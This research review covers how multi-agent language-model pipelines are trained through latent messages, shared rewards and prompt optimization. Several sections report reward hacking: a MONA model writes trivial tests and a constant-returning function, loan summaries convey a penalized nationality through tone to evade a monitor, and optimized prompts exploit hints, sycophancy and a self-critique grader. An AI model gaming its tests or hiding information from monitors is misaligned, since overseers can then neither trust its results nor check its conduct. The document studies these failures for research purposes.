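In DiffMAS, from Yu and colleagues, the agents share a cache of the numbers that a transformer stores for each token and reuses to generate later tokens. A Planner, a Critic and a Refiner each add to the cache, and a Solver reads it and writes the answer. Training changes only a small adapter on the model that all four share.

The training signal is supervised likelihood, not reward. Training raises the probability that the Solver gives to each token of a worked solution. This loss favors the particular steps in that solution, whereas a reward for correctness would give full credit to any route to the right answer.

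The table gives accuracy (%) for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult science questions, and OpenBookQA covers elementary science. The untrained shared cache is a system called LatentMAS.

| Benchmark | Single model | Text messages | Text messages, fine-tuned | Shared cache, untrained | DiffMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
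| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76.7 | 56.7 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 39.9 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 45.5 | 60.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 83.6 | 84.2 | 81.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 50.0% to 76.7% on AIME 2024, but fine-tuning the model on the same data and letting the agents exchange ordinary text gives the same score. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that learning the task could explain this whole gain, and they base their case for learned communication on the other benchmarks.

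That case is weaker than it looks, because the lead over fine-tuned text is only two problems on AIME 2025 and 13 questions (6.6 points) on GPQA-Diamond. If the two GPQA-Diamond scores came from independent samples of questions, the standard error of their difference would be about 5 points.

The 4.6-point lead on OpenBookQA is harder to attribute to chance, because that test used 1,000 questions. But LatentMAS matched DiffMAS's score without any training, and fine-tuning lowered the text version's score, so training the communication doesn't explain the lead. The fine-tuned text version also differs from DiffMAS in more than its messages, because its model was fine-tuned as a single agent rather than as part of a team.

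There was also little training. For mathematics, Yu and colleagues used 210 problems once each and updated the weights once per 64 batches, so they made at most four updates. Agents are unlikely to work out a new code in so few updates. The updates seem more likely to have adjusted how the model reads a cache it could already partly use, or how it writes out solutions.

It is also unclear whether the early agents learned anything from the final loss, because the paper's main text and main diagram contradict each other on whether gradients reach them. The appendix matches the main text but doesn't explain the diagram.

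Two further experiments don't resolve the contradiction. In one, Yu and colleagues replaced some agents' contributions with zeros during training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 76.7% to 70.0%, a difference of two problems, whether they removed the Critic, the Refiner, or both the Planner and the Critic. They take the equal drops as a sign that the Solver can still access every stage. The drops show at most that the Solver uses the early agents' contributions, not that training changed them.

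In the other version, each agent built its part of the cache independently, and the researchers joined the parts afterwards. With the same kind of fine-tuning, this version scored 60.0% on AIME 2024 and 48.4% on GPQA-Diamond. Agents seem to do better when they can read the earlier parts of the cache, but that is an effect of information passing forwards, not of gradients passing back. A more direct test would be to give the Planner its own adapter and train the system twice, once normally and once with a stop-gradient on the cache the Planner hands over. Any difference between the two Planners' contributions would come from the gradient that crosses the interface.

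### Gains with no signal to the sender

Systems that train nothing, such as LatentMAS, are a useful comparison because outcomes cannot change the sender's weights. In Yu and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B, LatentMAS matched or beat text messages on all six benchmarks. With a smaller model, it did worse than text on both science benchmarks. It also produced some strange failures. In one, the Solver received a problem about fitting rectangular boxes inside a sphere and began working on one about a tetrahedron instead.

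*J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) got more consistent results, also without training either model. The sender, Qwen3-8B, passes on blends of the words it was considering, along with activations from one of its middle layers. The receiver, the smaller Qwen3-4B, converts both into its own internal format. This beat text messages on all seven benchmarks, by 1.3 to 8.6 points. Since the sender was not trained, a lead over text is poor evidence that a sender has learned what its receiver needs.

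The receiver may not be using what the message contains. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this by giving the receiver a message that the sender had produced for a different problem. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, exchanging internal states raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15.00 points, and 8.33 of those points remained when the message came from the wrong problem. More than half of the gain therefore came from having some message of this kind, and only 6.67 points came from its content. Most of Qwen3-8B's gain also remained after the swap.

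In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) expect the content to matter most in channels trained for communication, and they name DiffMAS as a natural system to check next. Most methods don't involve such training. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 works on exchanging internal states, lists 13 as training-free.

### Training the sender

A trained message can have useful content even if the sender has learned nothing from its receiver. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, studied models that write by repeatedly revising a partly blank text. Two agents answered science questions that required combining two facts, and each agent had one. The receiver got 72.6% right with no message, 80.8% with the right messages, and 46.8% with messages meant for another question, so it was clearly using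 the content.

Gazzaev and colleagues passed no gradient from the receiver to the sender. They first trained the part that writes the message so that a separate classifier could recover the correct answer from it. They then froze that part and trained the receiver's side to read the message. The sender's training did use the correct answers, but in effect it optimized for a local standard, how easily a classifier could read the message.

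*Recursive Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes RecursiveMAS, a system in which gradients from the final loss pass between models. In one version, a Planner, a Critic and a Solver from three different model families pass internal states around a loop up to three times. The language models stay frozen, while small trainable networks called links convert one model's states into inputs for the next.

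Training has two stages. In the first, each agent separately trains a link inside it to make its internal states resemble the input vectors of the reference text. In the second, the system runs the whole loop, compares the Solver's output with the correct output, and backpropagates the loss through the frozen models to every link between agents.

This gives clearer evidence than DiffMAS that the final loss reaches the early part of a pipeline, because the link leaving the Planner has its own weights and only that loss trains them. The Planner itself doesn't change, so the system learns to translate the Planner's states for the next model.

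After three rounds, RecursiveMAS scored 86.7% on AIME 2025, against 73.3% for a version that exchanged text. On GPQA-Diamond it scored 66.2%, and the paper gives two figures for the text version, 58.6% and 61.6%. The two versions differ in both interface and training, so the gain could come from either. In a version with smaller models, training over more rounds improved accuracy, which is better evidence that the training helped. Researchers could measure how much the final loss contributes by comparing the links in RecursiveMAS with links trained only to translate between neighboring models.

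Zou and colleagues also give a reason to avoid text-like messages during training. Once a model is confident of its next word, a blend of word vectors barely responds to small changes in the model's state. With two possible words, the slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. They prove that a link avoids this problem under certain assumptions, but their bound covers only the slope of a single link, and the gradient also has to pass through the frozen models between links.

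Interlat, from Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, trains the sender itself. It works in two steps:

1. The sender, which writes plans, stays fixed while the receiver learns to act on the sender's internal states.
2. The receiver is then frozen, and a new sender learns to produce much shorter messages for it.

In the second step, gradients pass through the receiver into the sender. The two models have separate weights, which avoids the ambiguity of a shared adapter.

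The sender's training combines three losses. The task loss measures how well the frozen receiver predicts the correct actions. The agreement loss measures how closely the receiver's predictions match those it makes with a full-length message. The geometry loss keeps the short message pointing in roughly the same direction as the long one inside the receiver. Du and colleagues removed each in turn and measured success (%) on simulated household tasks, with messages 128 steps long:

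| Sender's training | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 68.10 | 62.94 |
| Without the task loss | 65.71 | 63.18 |
| Without the agreement loss | 64.76 | 60.20 |
| Without the geometry loss | 64.05 | 59.45 |

Removing the task loss hurt performance the least. Success fell by 2.4 points on seen tasks and rose slightly on unseen ones, with standard deviations of 1.4 to 3.6 points across three runs. The agreement loss also sends gradients through the receiver, but its target is the receiver's behavior with a longer message, whether or not that behavior succeeds. The sender therefore probably learned from its receiver mostly how to reproduce the effect of that longer message.

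The full-length messages came from a sender that had not been trained for this receiver, yet they worked better than the trained sender's messages, with 70.48% success on seen tasks and 65.42% on unseen ones. Training the sender through the receiver did cut the time to produce messages from 9.19 seconds to 2.25.

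## Experiments that train language-model pipelines on one shared reward

When the components of a pipeline exchange ordinary text, researchers can read the messages and see how training changed them. Cao and colleagues read the messages in the Everest pipeline and found that the Decomposer had begun writing answers into its sub-questions.

### Answers planted in sub-questions

The Decomposer was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the Solver was the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The questions came from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each question combines several simpler ones. Cao and colleagues used REINFORCE with a baseline computed from a group of four attempts at each question, and only a correct final answer earned reward. They trained for ten epochs and ran the experiment with three random seeds.

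The researchers checked whether the Decomposer kept to its role by measuring the share of sub-questions that contained the correct answer. That share rose from 14% to 60%, while final accuracy on 200 test questions rose by 31 percentage points, to 55%. They call this role drift, meaning that a component abandons its assigned job while the pipeline's final score holds or rises.

Accuracy fell to 5% when the researchers removed the supporting passages, so the answers came from those passages. The sub-questions became worse decompositions of the original question while the pipeline got better at answering, which is good evidence of shaping.

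It is less clear how much of the Solver's work the Decomposer took over. Cao and colleagues say that planted answers reduce the Solver to copying. But in their published example, the question is which other county borders the county that contains Imperial, Texas. The Decomposer wrote "Pecos County" into two sub-questions, but the final answer was Crockett County, which the Solver still had to find. If the measure counts intermediate answers such as Pecos County, the 60% includes some cases where the Solver had more to do than copy.

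### Holding the Decomposer to its role

Cao and colleagues then trained the same pipeline with a penalty called Role Anchor. It compares the Decomposer's predictions under two prompts. The role prompt contains the rule against naming answers, while the neutral prompt asks for sub-questions without that rule. For each possible next token v, the effect of the role prompt is

u(v) = log p(v | role prompt) − log p(v | neutral prompt)

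The method takes the five likeliest tokens and subtracts their average u from each, giving ū. The penalty is the average squared change in ū since before training:

L = average of (ū_now(v) − ū_before(v))²

Training then maximizes E[R] − λL, where λ sets the penalty's strength.

For example, suppose the only candidates are "Nepal" and "#1". Before training, the Decomposer writes "Nepal" 50% of the time under the neutral prompt and 20% under the role prompt, so ū is −0.69 for "Nepal" and 0.69 for "#1". If training makes it write "Nepal" 90% of the time under both prompts, the role prompt no longer has an effect, so both values of ū become 0 and the penalty is 0.48.

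The penalty protects only the effect of the prompt, so the behaviour itself can still change. If the Decomposer wrote "Nepal" 90% of the time under the neutral prompt and 69% under the role prompt, both values of ū would be the same as before training and the penalty would be zero, even though it would now name Nepal more than three times as often in normal use. This did not happen in the experiment, where the share of sub-questions containing answers stayed near 14%.

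With Role Anchor at λ = 1, accuracy rose by 5.7 points instead of 31. Cao and colleagues estimate that 86% of the gain was lost, plus or minus 19 percentage points across seeds. Comparing the average gains gives a loss of 82%. With only three seeds, the data are consistent with losing anywhere from about two-thirds of the gain to all of it.

They interpret this figure as the part of the gain that depended on role drift. This interpretation assumes the penalty blocked only the shortcut, but it may also have blocked useful learning. As they raised the penalty strength λ from 0 to 1, planted answers became rarer, with small exceptions. Accuracy was lowest at medium strengths and partly recovered to 35% at λ = 1. If the penalty removed only the shortcut, accuracy should not have recovered while planted answers kept becoming rarer. They suggest that a strong penalty forces the Decomposer to find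 a legitimate strategy. The recovery could also be noise, since accuracy in the main experiment was 30% at the same strength.

Cao and colleagues also compared the directions in which successive epochs moved the Decomposer's weights. Without the penalty, the updates pointed in similar directions, most strongly around the time that planted answers began to increase rapidly. With the penalty, the updates were almost unrelated to one another and had almost no component along the direction associated with role drift. The researchers conclude that the penalty redirects learning rather than merely suppressing it. But nearly random updates would also have almost no component along any chosen direction, so the result is equally consistent with a Decomposer that was learning very little.

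The penalty needs access to the module's weights and token probabilities. It can't protect a pipeline during prompt optimization, because the optimizer changes the role prompt itself.

In a second pipeline, one module wrote a search query, a fixed search tool fetched a passage, and a Reader answered yes or no. During training, the Reader increasingly ignored the passage and answered from memory. When the researchers swapped in a passage that implied the opposite answer, the share of the Reader's answers that matched it fell from 86% to 54%, close to guessing. This case is less relevant to early components because the Reader comes last. The query writer came earlier, but Cao and colleagues report no test of whether it kept to its role.

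### How much depends on a weak Solver

Cao and colleagues chose such a small Solver partly to mimic systems in which a large model plans for cheaper ones, and partly to amplify role drift. A weak Solver makes the drift easier to detect, but it also makes the 60% a poor guide to other pipelines. They did not repeat the experiment with a stronger Solver.

The downstream model can also have billions of parameters. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor to discuss mathematics problems with a fixed 8-billion-parameter student. After each dialogue, the student attempted the problem several times, and the tutor's reward depended on how often the student solved it. In some versions, a language model also judged each dialogue several times, and the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward if it rejected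 the dialogue even once, for example because the tutor gave away the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate (points) | Dialogues that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without the penalty, the tutor gave away the solution about three times as often as before training. The student was slightly larger than the tutor, but the researchers had picked problems that a similar model solved between 1% and 60% of the time. The pressure to give away answers therefore seems to depend on whether the downstream model often fails at the task, whatever its size.

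The tutor kept much more of its improvement under a penalty than Cao and colleagues' pipeline did. The unpenalized tutor gained 24.9 points over the untrained one. A penalty of 0.5 brought leaks below their starting rate while removing only 21% of that gain, and a penalty of 1.5 removed 60%. One likely reason for the difference is that a tutor can help in many legitimate ways, such as asking questions and correcting mistakes over several turns, while a Decomposer that sends a single list to a weak Solver has fewer options.

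A judge also needs a definition of giving away an answer. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes a stricter rule, in which a dialogue fails if the tutor states the solution or leaves the student only a trivial step. The rule is a fixed condition, so a higher student success rate can't make up for breaking it.

Work can also move to an earlier component without improving the result. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system in which one model alternates between planning and carrying out the reasoning, and both roles receive the same final reward. After training, the reasoning role often copied or summarized the plan, or wrote nothing. Accuracy on the MATH-500 problems went from 75.0% to 74.4%.

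Zhang and colleagues trace this partly to the training formula, which divides each run's update by its number of turns. Each turn in a successful two-turn run therefore gets twice the weight of a turn in a successful four-turn run. Runs with a lazy reasoner tended to be shorter, so training favored them. The researchers' theorem implies that short runs are at a disadvantage when they fail, because dividing by fewer turns makes the push away from a failed run larger, although the researchers say the opposite. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it.

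Therefore, a planner taking over another component's job does not by itself show that training pulled it toward downstream success. The evidence is stronger for Cao and colleagues' Decomposer because accuracy rose sharply as planted answers increased.

### Blocking credit from a later step

One can test for this pull directly by keeping every reward and blocking only the credit that passes from a later step to an earlier one. Farquhar and colleagues did this in *MONA*'s test-writing experiment, where Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for each problem and then the code.

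Another model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, ignoring how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the fraction of those tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score.

By 300 to 400 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was writing better code, but its tests had started to cover a narrower range of inputs. One problem asked for a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word. The model's tests used only single words or an empty string, so they never checked the function on a sentence.

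After about 500 steps, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Skipping the sort also saved eight characters, which raised the reward by 0.016. Later, the code returned a constant.

In the comparison version, where each step learned only from its own score, the model wrote code that did sort the list. Farquhar and colleagues ran ten seeds of each version and confirmed that both had tried the shortcut during training.

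In both versions, the same model wrote the tests and the code, so training on the code could have changed the tests as a side effect in either one. Only the version with credit from the later step learned to write trivial tests. The experiment is therefore stronger causal evidence than Cao and colleagues' experiment, although its task is more artificial.

The two experiments also differ in how the early step went wrong. The Decomposer broke an explicit rule. MONA's local standard had no requirement for coverage, so ten copies of a correct test could still earn full marks, and the later reward determined how broad the tests would be.

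In another experiment in the same paper, an early step adapted to a particular receiver. The model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had invented data in which nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the summaries conveyed it through their tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

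Early in training, a frozen copy of the original model could use these summaries almost as well as the trained model could. Later, the trained model became better at reading them, while the frozen copy's results got worse. This difference shows that the summaries, which at first would have swayed any similar model, became more specific to the model that trained with them.

### Habit or aim

None of this shows that Cao and colleagues' Decomposer represents the Solver's success. With only one Solver in training, copying names from the passages would have earned just as much reward. The Decomposer already did some of this before training, when 13% of its sub-questions contained answers under the role prompt and 21% did under the neutral prompt.

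The share of planted answers tripled in one epoch. A simple habit can also accelerate, so the sudden rise doesn't establish that the Decomposer had learned what the Solver needed. In the two-message pipeline, a policy gradient changes the probability p of writing "Nepal" at a speed proportional to [p(1 − p)]². The probability therefore changes more than four times as fast at 50% as at 14%, even though the module contains only a single number and can't represent a Solver.

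Cao and colleagues suspect the shortcut may fail with a new downstream module, but they did not test this. The Decomposer writes all its sub-questions before the Solver responds, so it cannot detect a change of Solver.

A tutor would be easier to test because it sees the student's replies. Researchers could train one with students of varying ability and check whether it gives away more of the answer when a student struggles. Some of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutors also wrote private plans before speaking, and researchers could check these for reasoning about the student's chances of success.

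### Credit for what each component adds

A shared reward gives a component full credit even when its message made no difference. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, tried to correct this in a pipeline where a Thinker writes some reasoning and a Solver writes the final answer. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver attempt each problem alone. The Thinker's credit is

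credit = reward with the Thinker − reward without it

The credit is 1 if the Solver succeeds only with the Thinker's help, 0 if it succeeds either way, and −1 if the Thinker's message makes it fail.

On average, this doesn't change what the Thinker learns. Li and colleagues prove that the solo attempt is only a baseline, so the incentive for downstream success stays the same. A Thinker that gives the Solver the answer still gets the maximum credit whenever the Solver would have failed alone.

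The change might still reduce noise. Li and colleagues compare CCPO's variance with that of a shared reward without any baseline, but the GRPO training in their experiments already subtracts a group average. Suppose that the Solver in the two-message pipeline could also attempt the question alone, and succeeded 40% of the time. Ignoring GRPO's rescaling, and assuming large groups, the variance of the Decomposer's estimate would be:

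| What the method subtracts | Variance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14 |
| One solo attempt per run | 0.12 |
| The group average | 0.05 |
| One solo attempt per run, then the group average | 0.11 |

The solo attempts help if there is no other baseline. Subtracting the group average already removes the shared level of success, so each solo attempt then adds mostly random noise. Averaging many solo attempts would avoid this but require more computation.

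CCPO beat shared reward on MATH-500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 problems, for all four models trained with GRPO. These were single runs. On AMC23, another mathematics test, CCPO ranged from 15 points better than shared reward to 12.5 points worse.

The gains may come from a better Solver rather than better messages. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full CCPO pipeline scored 77.6% on MATH-500. Its trained Solver scored 76.0% without the Thinker, slightly above the 75.4% that the full pipeline scored when trained on shared reward. With Llama-3.1-8B, the CCPO-trained Solver alone also beat the full shared-reward pipeline, by a smaller margin. CCPO partly rewards the Solver for succeeding alone, so it may produce a Solver that needs less help. That would indirectly weaken the pressure on the Thinker to plant answers.

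*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a training method that changes the planner's objective. The planner hands subtasks to workers, and one model plays every role. The planner and workers all receive the shared reward and a smaller reward for valid tool calls. Each worker also receives credit for the difference between the actual result and the result with its contribution masked. The planner receives extra credit proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

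SHARP is inspired by the Shapley value, which averages what a member adds to every possible subgroup of a team. SHARP's approximation removes only one worker at a time from the full team, which matters when workers overlap. If either of two workers could have produced the right answer alone, the Shapley value gives each half the credit, but SHARP gives them none because when one is removed, the other still produces the answer.

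The planner therefore receives more reward when success depends on a particular worker. Suppose one plan relies on a single essential worker and succeeds 80% of the time, while another uses two workers who can cover for each other and succeeds 90% of the time. If neither worker in the second plan is ever essential, the planner receives no extra credit for it. Training will then favor the less reliable plan if the extra credit has more than an eighth of the weight of the shared reward.

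SHARP can thus put less weight on the final result and more on useful delegation. That could discourage a planner from doing all the work itself, since the planner would get no extra reward from a worker that only repeats information the planner already has. The researchers did not test this or measure role drift.

With Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.56% over four sets of research and reasoning tasks, while MATPO, which gave every agent the shared reward, averaged 30.81%. On MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.00% without the extra credit, 47.60% with it for the planner only, 48.00% for workers only, and 50.76% for both. All roles share weights, so even the planner-only gain doesn't show that the planner's own messages improved.

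The share of worker calls that made the result worse fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share that improved it rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. About 83% of calls still made no difference to the score when masked.

### Preferences between final outputs

A pipeline can also learn from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, adapted Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to make preferred outputs more likely relative to rejected ones. Their version, SysDPO, applies this to whole runs. The probability of a run is the product of each component's probabilities, so in logarithms

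log p(run) = log p(message | input) + log p(output | message)

When one final output is preferred to another, training makes the message that led to the preferred output more likely and the message that led to the other less likely. Nobody has to judge the messages themselves, because the preferences compare only final outputs. In the two-message pipeline, if one run sent "Nepal", another sent "#1", and only one of them succeeded, the successful run would be the one that sent "Nepal" in six out of seven cases. Training on these preferences would therefore favor "Nepal".

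In one experiment, a language model wrote three captions for an image generator. The images had to show a steady change, such as a cat becoming angrier. The preferences used for training depended only on scores for the finished images.

| Components trained | Image sequences in the correct order |
|---|---|
| Neither | 32% |
| Image generator only | 38% |
| Language model only | 65% |
| Both | 73% |

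Training only the upstream language model, with the image generator frozen, more than doubled success, so the improvement must have come through the captions. The preferred and rejected images came from Stable Diffusion XL, while training used Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the language model may have learned to write captions that work well for image generators in general rather than for one in particular. The result doesn't show that the captions got worse when judged on their own.

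The second experiment used two language models with separate weights. The first drafted an answer and the second revised it. The dataset contained preferred and rejected final answers but no drafts, so Wang and colleagues sampled two drafts during each training step. In the gradient for the preferred answer, each draft's weight is proportional to

p(draft | question) × p(preferred answer | question, draft)

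If the two drafts are equally likely, and one makes the second model three times as likely to write the preferred answer, that draft gets three-quarters of the weight. The same calculation for the rejected answer has the opposite effect. The first model can therefore learn from how its drafts change the second model's answer probabilities, without anyone grading the drafts.

When Wang and colleagues trained only the first model, an automated judge preferred the pipeline's answers to those of the untrained pipeline in 60.4% of comparisons. Training only the second model gave 63.9%, and training both gave 66.4%. Training each model independently to produce preferred answers gave 57.3%. With 193 test questions, the standard error of each figure is about 3.5 points. The gain from training the first model alone is fairly clear, but the advantage of joint over separate training is less certain.

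The version used for images learned from a fixed set of runs. This may limit role drift, because training can't reinforce a planted answer that never appears in the data. The version used for text sampled new drafts throughout training, so it had more chances to find such shortcuts. In that pipeline, though, the first model was supposed to write the answer in its draft.

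## Experiments on what optimized prompts teach a module

Reading an optimized prompt doesn't show whether the module learned its content from the final score, or whether the module uses that content at all.

### A search prompt that gained a purpose

Agrawal and colleagues published a prompt that GEPA wrote for a pipeline that answers HotpotQA questions. The pipeline searches with the original question, summarizes what it finds, writes a second query, searches again and then answers. Before optimization, the module that writes the second query had a one-line instruction: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The instruction did not explain what the query was for.

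GEPA's version, written for GPT-4.1 Mini, has several sections. It explains that the first search usually covers only one entity, and that the new query should find the "missing pieces" that the final answer still needs. It tells the module not to rephrase the question or ask again for facts already in the summary. In one of its examples, the summary has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should name the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

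The module's instructions now refer to a later stage of the pipeline. Under this prompt, a good query fills a gap in what the answering module will receive.

This is weaker evidence that the final score taught the module its purpose. GEPA's feedback named the missing documents at each stage, so the instruction to find them could have come from there. By default, GEPA also instructs its reflection model to describe the task in detail. The original line said so little that explaining the job could have helped a great deal by itself. Doing the job well also serves the outcome here, because a query that finds the missing documents is both a good second query and a useful one. The example therefore can't show which would prevail if the job and the outcome conflicted, as they do in the Everest pipeline.

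Developers can also supply the purpose themselves. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) describes an optimizer that is instructed to "optimize each prompt for its downstream consumer" and to trace how data flows between modules first. A prompt from that optimizer might mention the module that receives its output even if the scores had not influenced the prompt.

GEPA raised the pipeline's accuracy from 38.00% to 69.00% on 300 test questions, but it could edit every module's prompt, so we can't attribute the gain to the search prompt alone. Agrawal and colleagues also report that TextGrad, which can't use separate feedback for each module, reached 62.33%. Most of the gain was therefore possible without giving each module its own list of missing documents. They found that MIPROv2, a version of MIPRO, stayed at 38.00% when it could change only the instructions. Its proposer receives no descriptions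 of particular failures, so this result suggests that such descriptions were useful here.

One set of prompts that GEPA tuned with Qwen3-8B running every module also worked when GPT-4.1 Mini ran every module. Accuracy was 65.67%, and the improvement was 89% of the gain from tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. Most of the benefit was therefore not specific to one downstream model. That fits an instruction to find missing information, which would help almost any model that reads the module's output. A habit of writing "Nepal" for a weak Solver would probably transfer less well.

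One could directly test whether the stated purpose matters by deleting the sentences about the final answer, keeping the practical tips, and seeing whether accuracy falls.

### Feedback with the wrong answers

If written criticism works like a gradient, a critic given wrong answers should push the prompt in the wrong direction. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a single prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its main procedure was a chain of criticism and rewriting like TextGrad's.

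The experiments used three datasets: the GPQA Diamond science questions, the Web of Lies logic puzzles about who is telling the truth, and Multistep Arithmetic, which uses invented operators. In the wrong-answer runs, the feedback compared each response with an incorrect answer, such as the multiple-choice option after the right one. Each run made ten updates, with three questions per update.

In naive runs, every new prompt automatically replaced the old one. The researchers did 30 of these runs for each setting. In validated runs, they generated three candidate prompts per update and kept the best one only if it beat the current prompt on 50 separate questions. Validated runs used many more tokens, so they did only five for each setting.

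Wrong answers did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 12 main comparisons. The smallest p-value was 0.198, above the significance threshold of 0.0125. If wrong answers did no harm, a loss at least as large as the one in that comparison would appear by chance about 20% of the time.

The naive runs had no acceptance test, so outcomes could influence the prompt only through the feedback. Corrupting the answers in that feedback made no detectable difference, so much of the improvement from optimization probably didn't depend on knowing the right answers. The model that wrote the feedback could still read the questions and responses and draw on its own knowledge.

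The experiment could have missed real losses in accuracy from wrong answers, though. Each naive comparison had a 79% chance of detecting a loss of 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect, but only about a 36% chance of detecting a loss of half a standard deviation. Each validated comparison had a 12% chance of detecting even the large effect, so those runs provide almost no evidence either way.

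Leaving out the answers hurt performance in the naive Web of Lies runs, but not detectably in the other settings. Even a wrong answer may contain useful information, such as the form answers take or that "unknown" is often not the expected answer.

Melcer and colleagues think optimization mostly teaches the general format of a task and broad advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping the answer within the length limit. It rarely adds an insight from any particular question. Asking a model to improve the prompt without showing it any data raised accuracy on two of the three datasets, though feedback usually worked better.

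They traced one successful instruction to its source. In a Web of Lies run, Claude answered "unknown" for all three characters in several puzzles. Its critic, another model without access to the correct answer, asserted that all three characters in one puzzle were telling the truth, when in fact one character's status could not be determined. The feedback then stated that these puzzles always have definite answers, and the optimizer added a warning never to accept "unknown" too early.

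The warning's claim is false, but the warning helped because most of Claude's "unknown" answers were wrong. When the researchers tested the prompt's eight sections separately, the section with the warning had a clear effect on accuracy. Feedback based on the true answers usually produced gentler advice, such as trying several approaches before giving up. This advice was more accurate but less effective, because Claude often only partly followed it.

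In a follow-up experiment in the same setting, validated runs beat naive runs when each update had five candidate prompts (p = 0.0014), but validation had no detectable benefit when there was only one. This suggests that validation helped mainly by choosing among several prompts rather than by blocking harmful ones.

*STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of examples for feedback can greatly affect accuracy. One update based on a question the model had got wrong raised accuracy from 74.1% to 88.9%, while an update to the same starting prompt based on a question it had got right lowered accuracy to 38.5%. After 12 steps of updates without a check, the prompt was more than 1,000 tokens long and its accuracy had fallen to 73.2%. Melcer and colleagues saw no such overfitting in 100 steps.

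The two sets of results contradict each other less than they appear to, because Xu and colleagues changed which responses the critic discussed, while Melcer and colleagues changed the answers it compared those responses with. A critic may be able to improve a prompt once it receives a signal that something went wrong, even if the answer it treats as correct is wrong.

Neither experiment shows what happens when feedback crosses from one module to another. In a pipeline, the correct answer may matter more because the critic needs it to work out which module failed. In FlowBot's example about Bucknell University, the critic blamed the verification step because that step had replaced the correct year. A critic given an answer that matched neither step's year would have had no good reason to blame verification rather than extraction. But general advice about format could help an upstream module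 even if the critic had not identified which module failed.

### A flaw that reflection missed

An optimizer can fail if its reflection model never finds the real problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues (*Reflection in the Dark*, 2026) gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After optimization, accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%.

The paper's own optimizer, VISTA, reached 87.57% from the same starting prompt, so the task was well within the model's ability. VISTA separates guessing what is wrong from rewriting the prompt. It labels each guess, tests several in parallel and sometimes restarts from a random point.

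The size of GEPA's drop is surprising because the original prompt remains a candidate until the end. With 50 validation questions, a prompt with a true accuracy of 13.5% would outscore one at 23.8% less than 10% of the time, and with 300 it would almost never do so. A small validation set could explain the result, as could validation questions that differed from the test questions.

GEPA often recovers from a bad start. In *ESPO* (2026), it began with deliberately weak prompts on seven datasets and raised average accuracy from 31.12% to 70.91%. One prompt told the model to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets, a flaw that a reflection model can spot by reading. Bootstrapped examples did not help from the same starting point, averaging 29.65%, apparently because they reinforced the misleading instruction. In a pipeline, the flaw may be harder to spot because it could be in a different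 module from the one whose prompt the optimizer is editing.

### Exploits written into the prompt

Optimization can also teach a module to exploit flaws in its score. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, studied whether the resulting prompts say so. They built three environments in which the reward favors behaviour that a developer would not want:

- **Hinted MMLU** uses multiple-choice questions from a test of general knowledge. Half of them contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and on those questions only the hinted answer earns reward.
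- **Targeted Sycophancy** simulates users who ask about delusional ideas. If the user's history shows uncritical trust in AI, the model earns reward for agreeing. With skeptical users, it earns reward for a sensible reply.
- **Word Chain** asks the model to link two words through common phrases, then list reasons why the links might be invalid. The grader reads that list, so the model can earn more by not criticizing its own work.

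Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA to optimize the system prompt of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and separately trained the same model with reinforcement learning. For responses that used the exploit, they used a judge model to check whether the GEPA prompt, or the trained model's written reasoning, contained a stated intention to use it.

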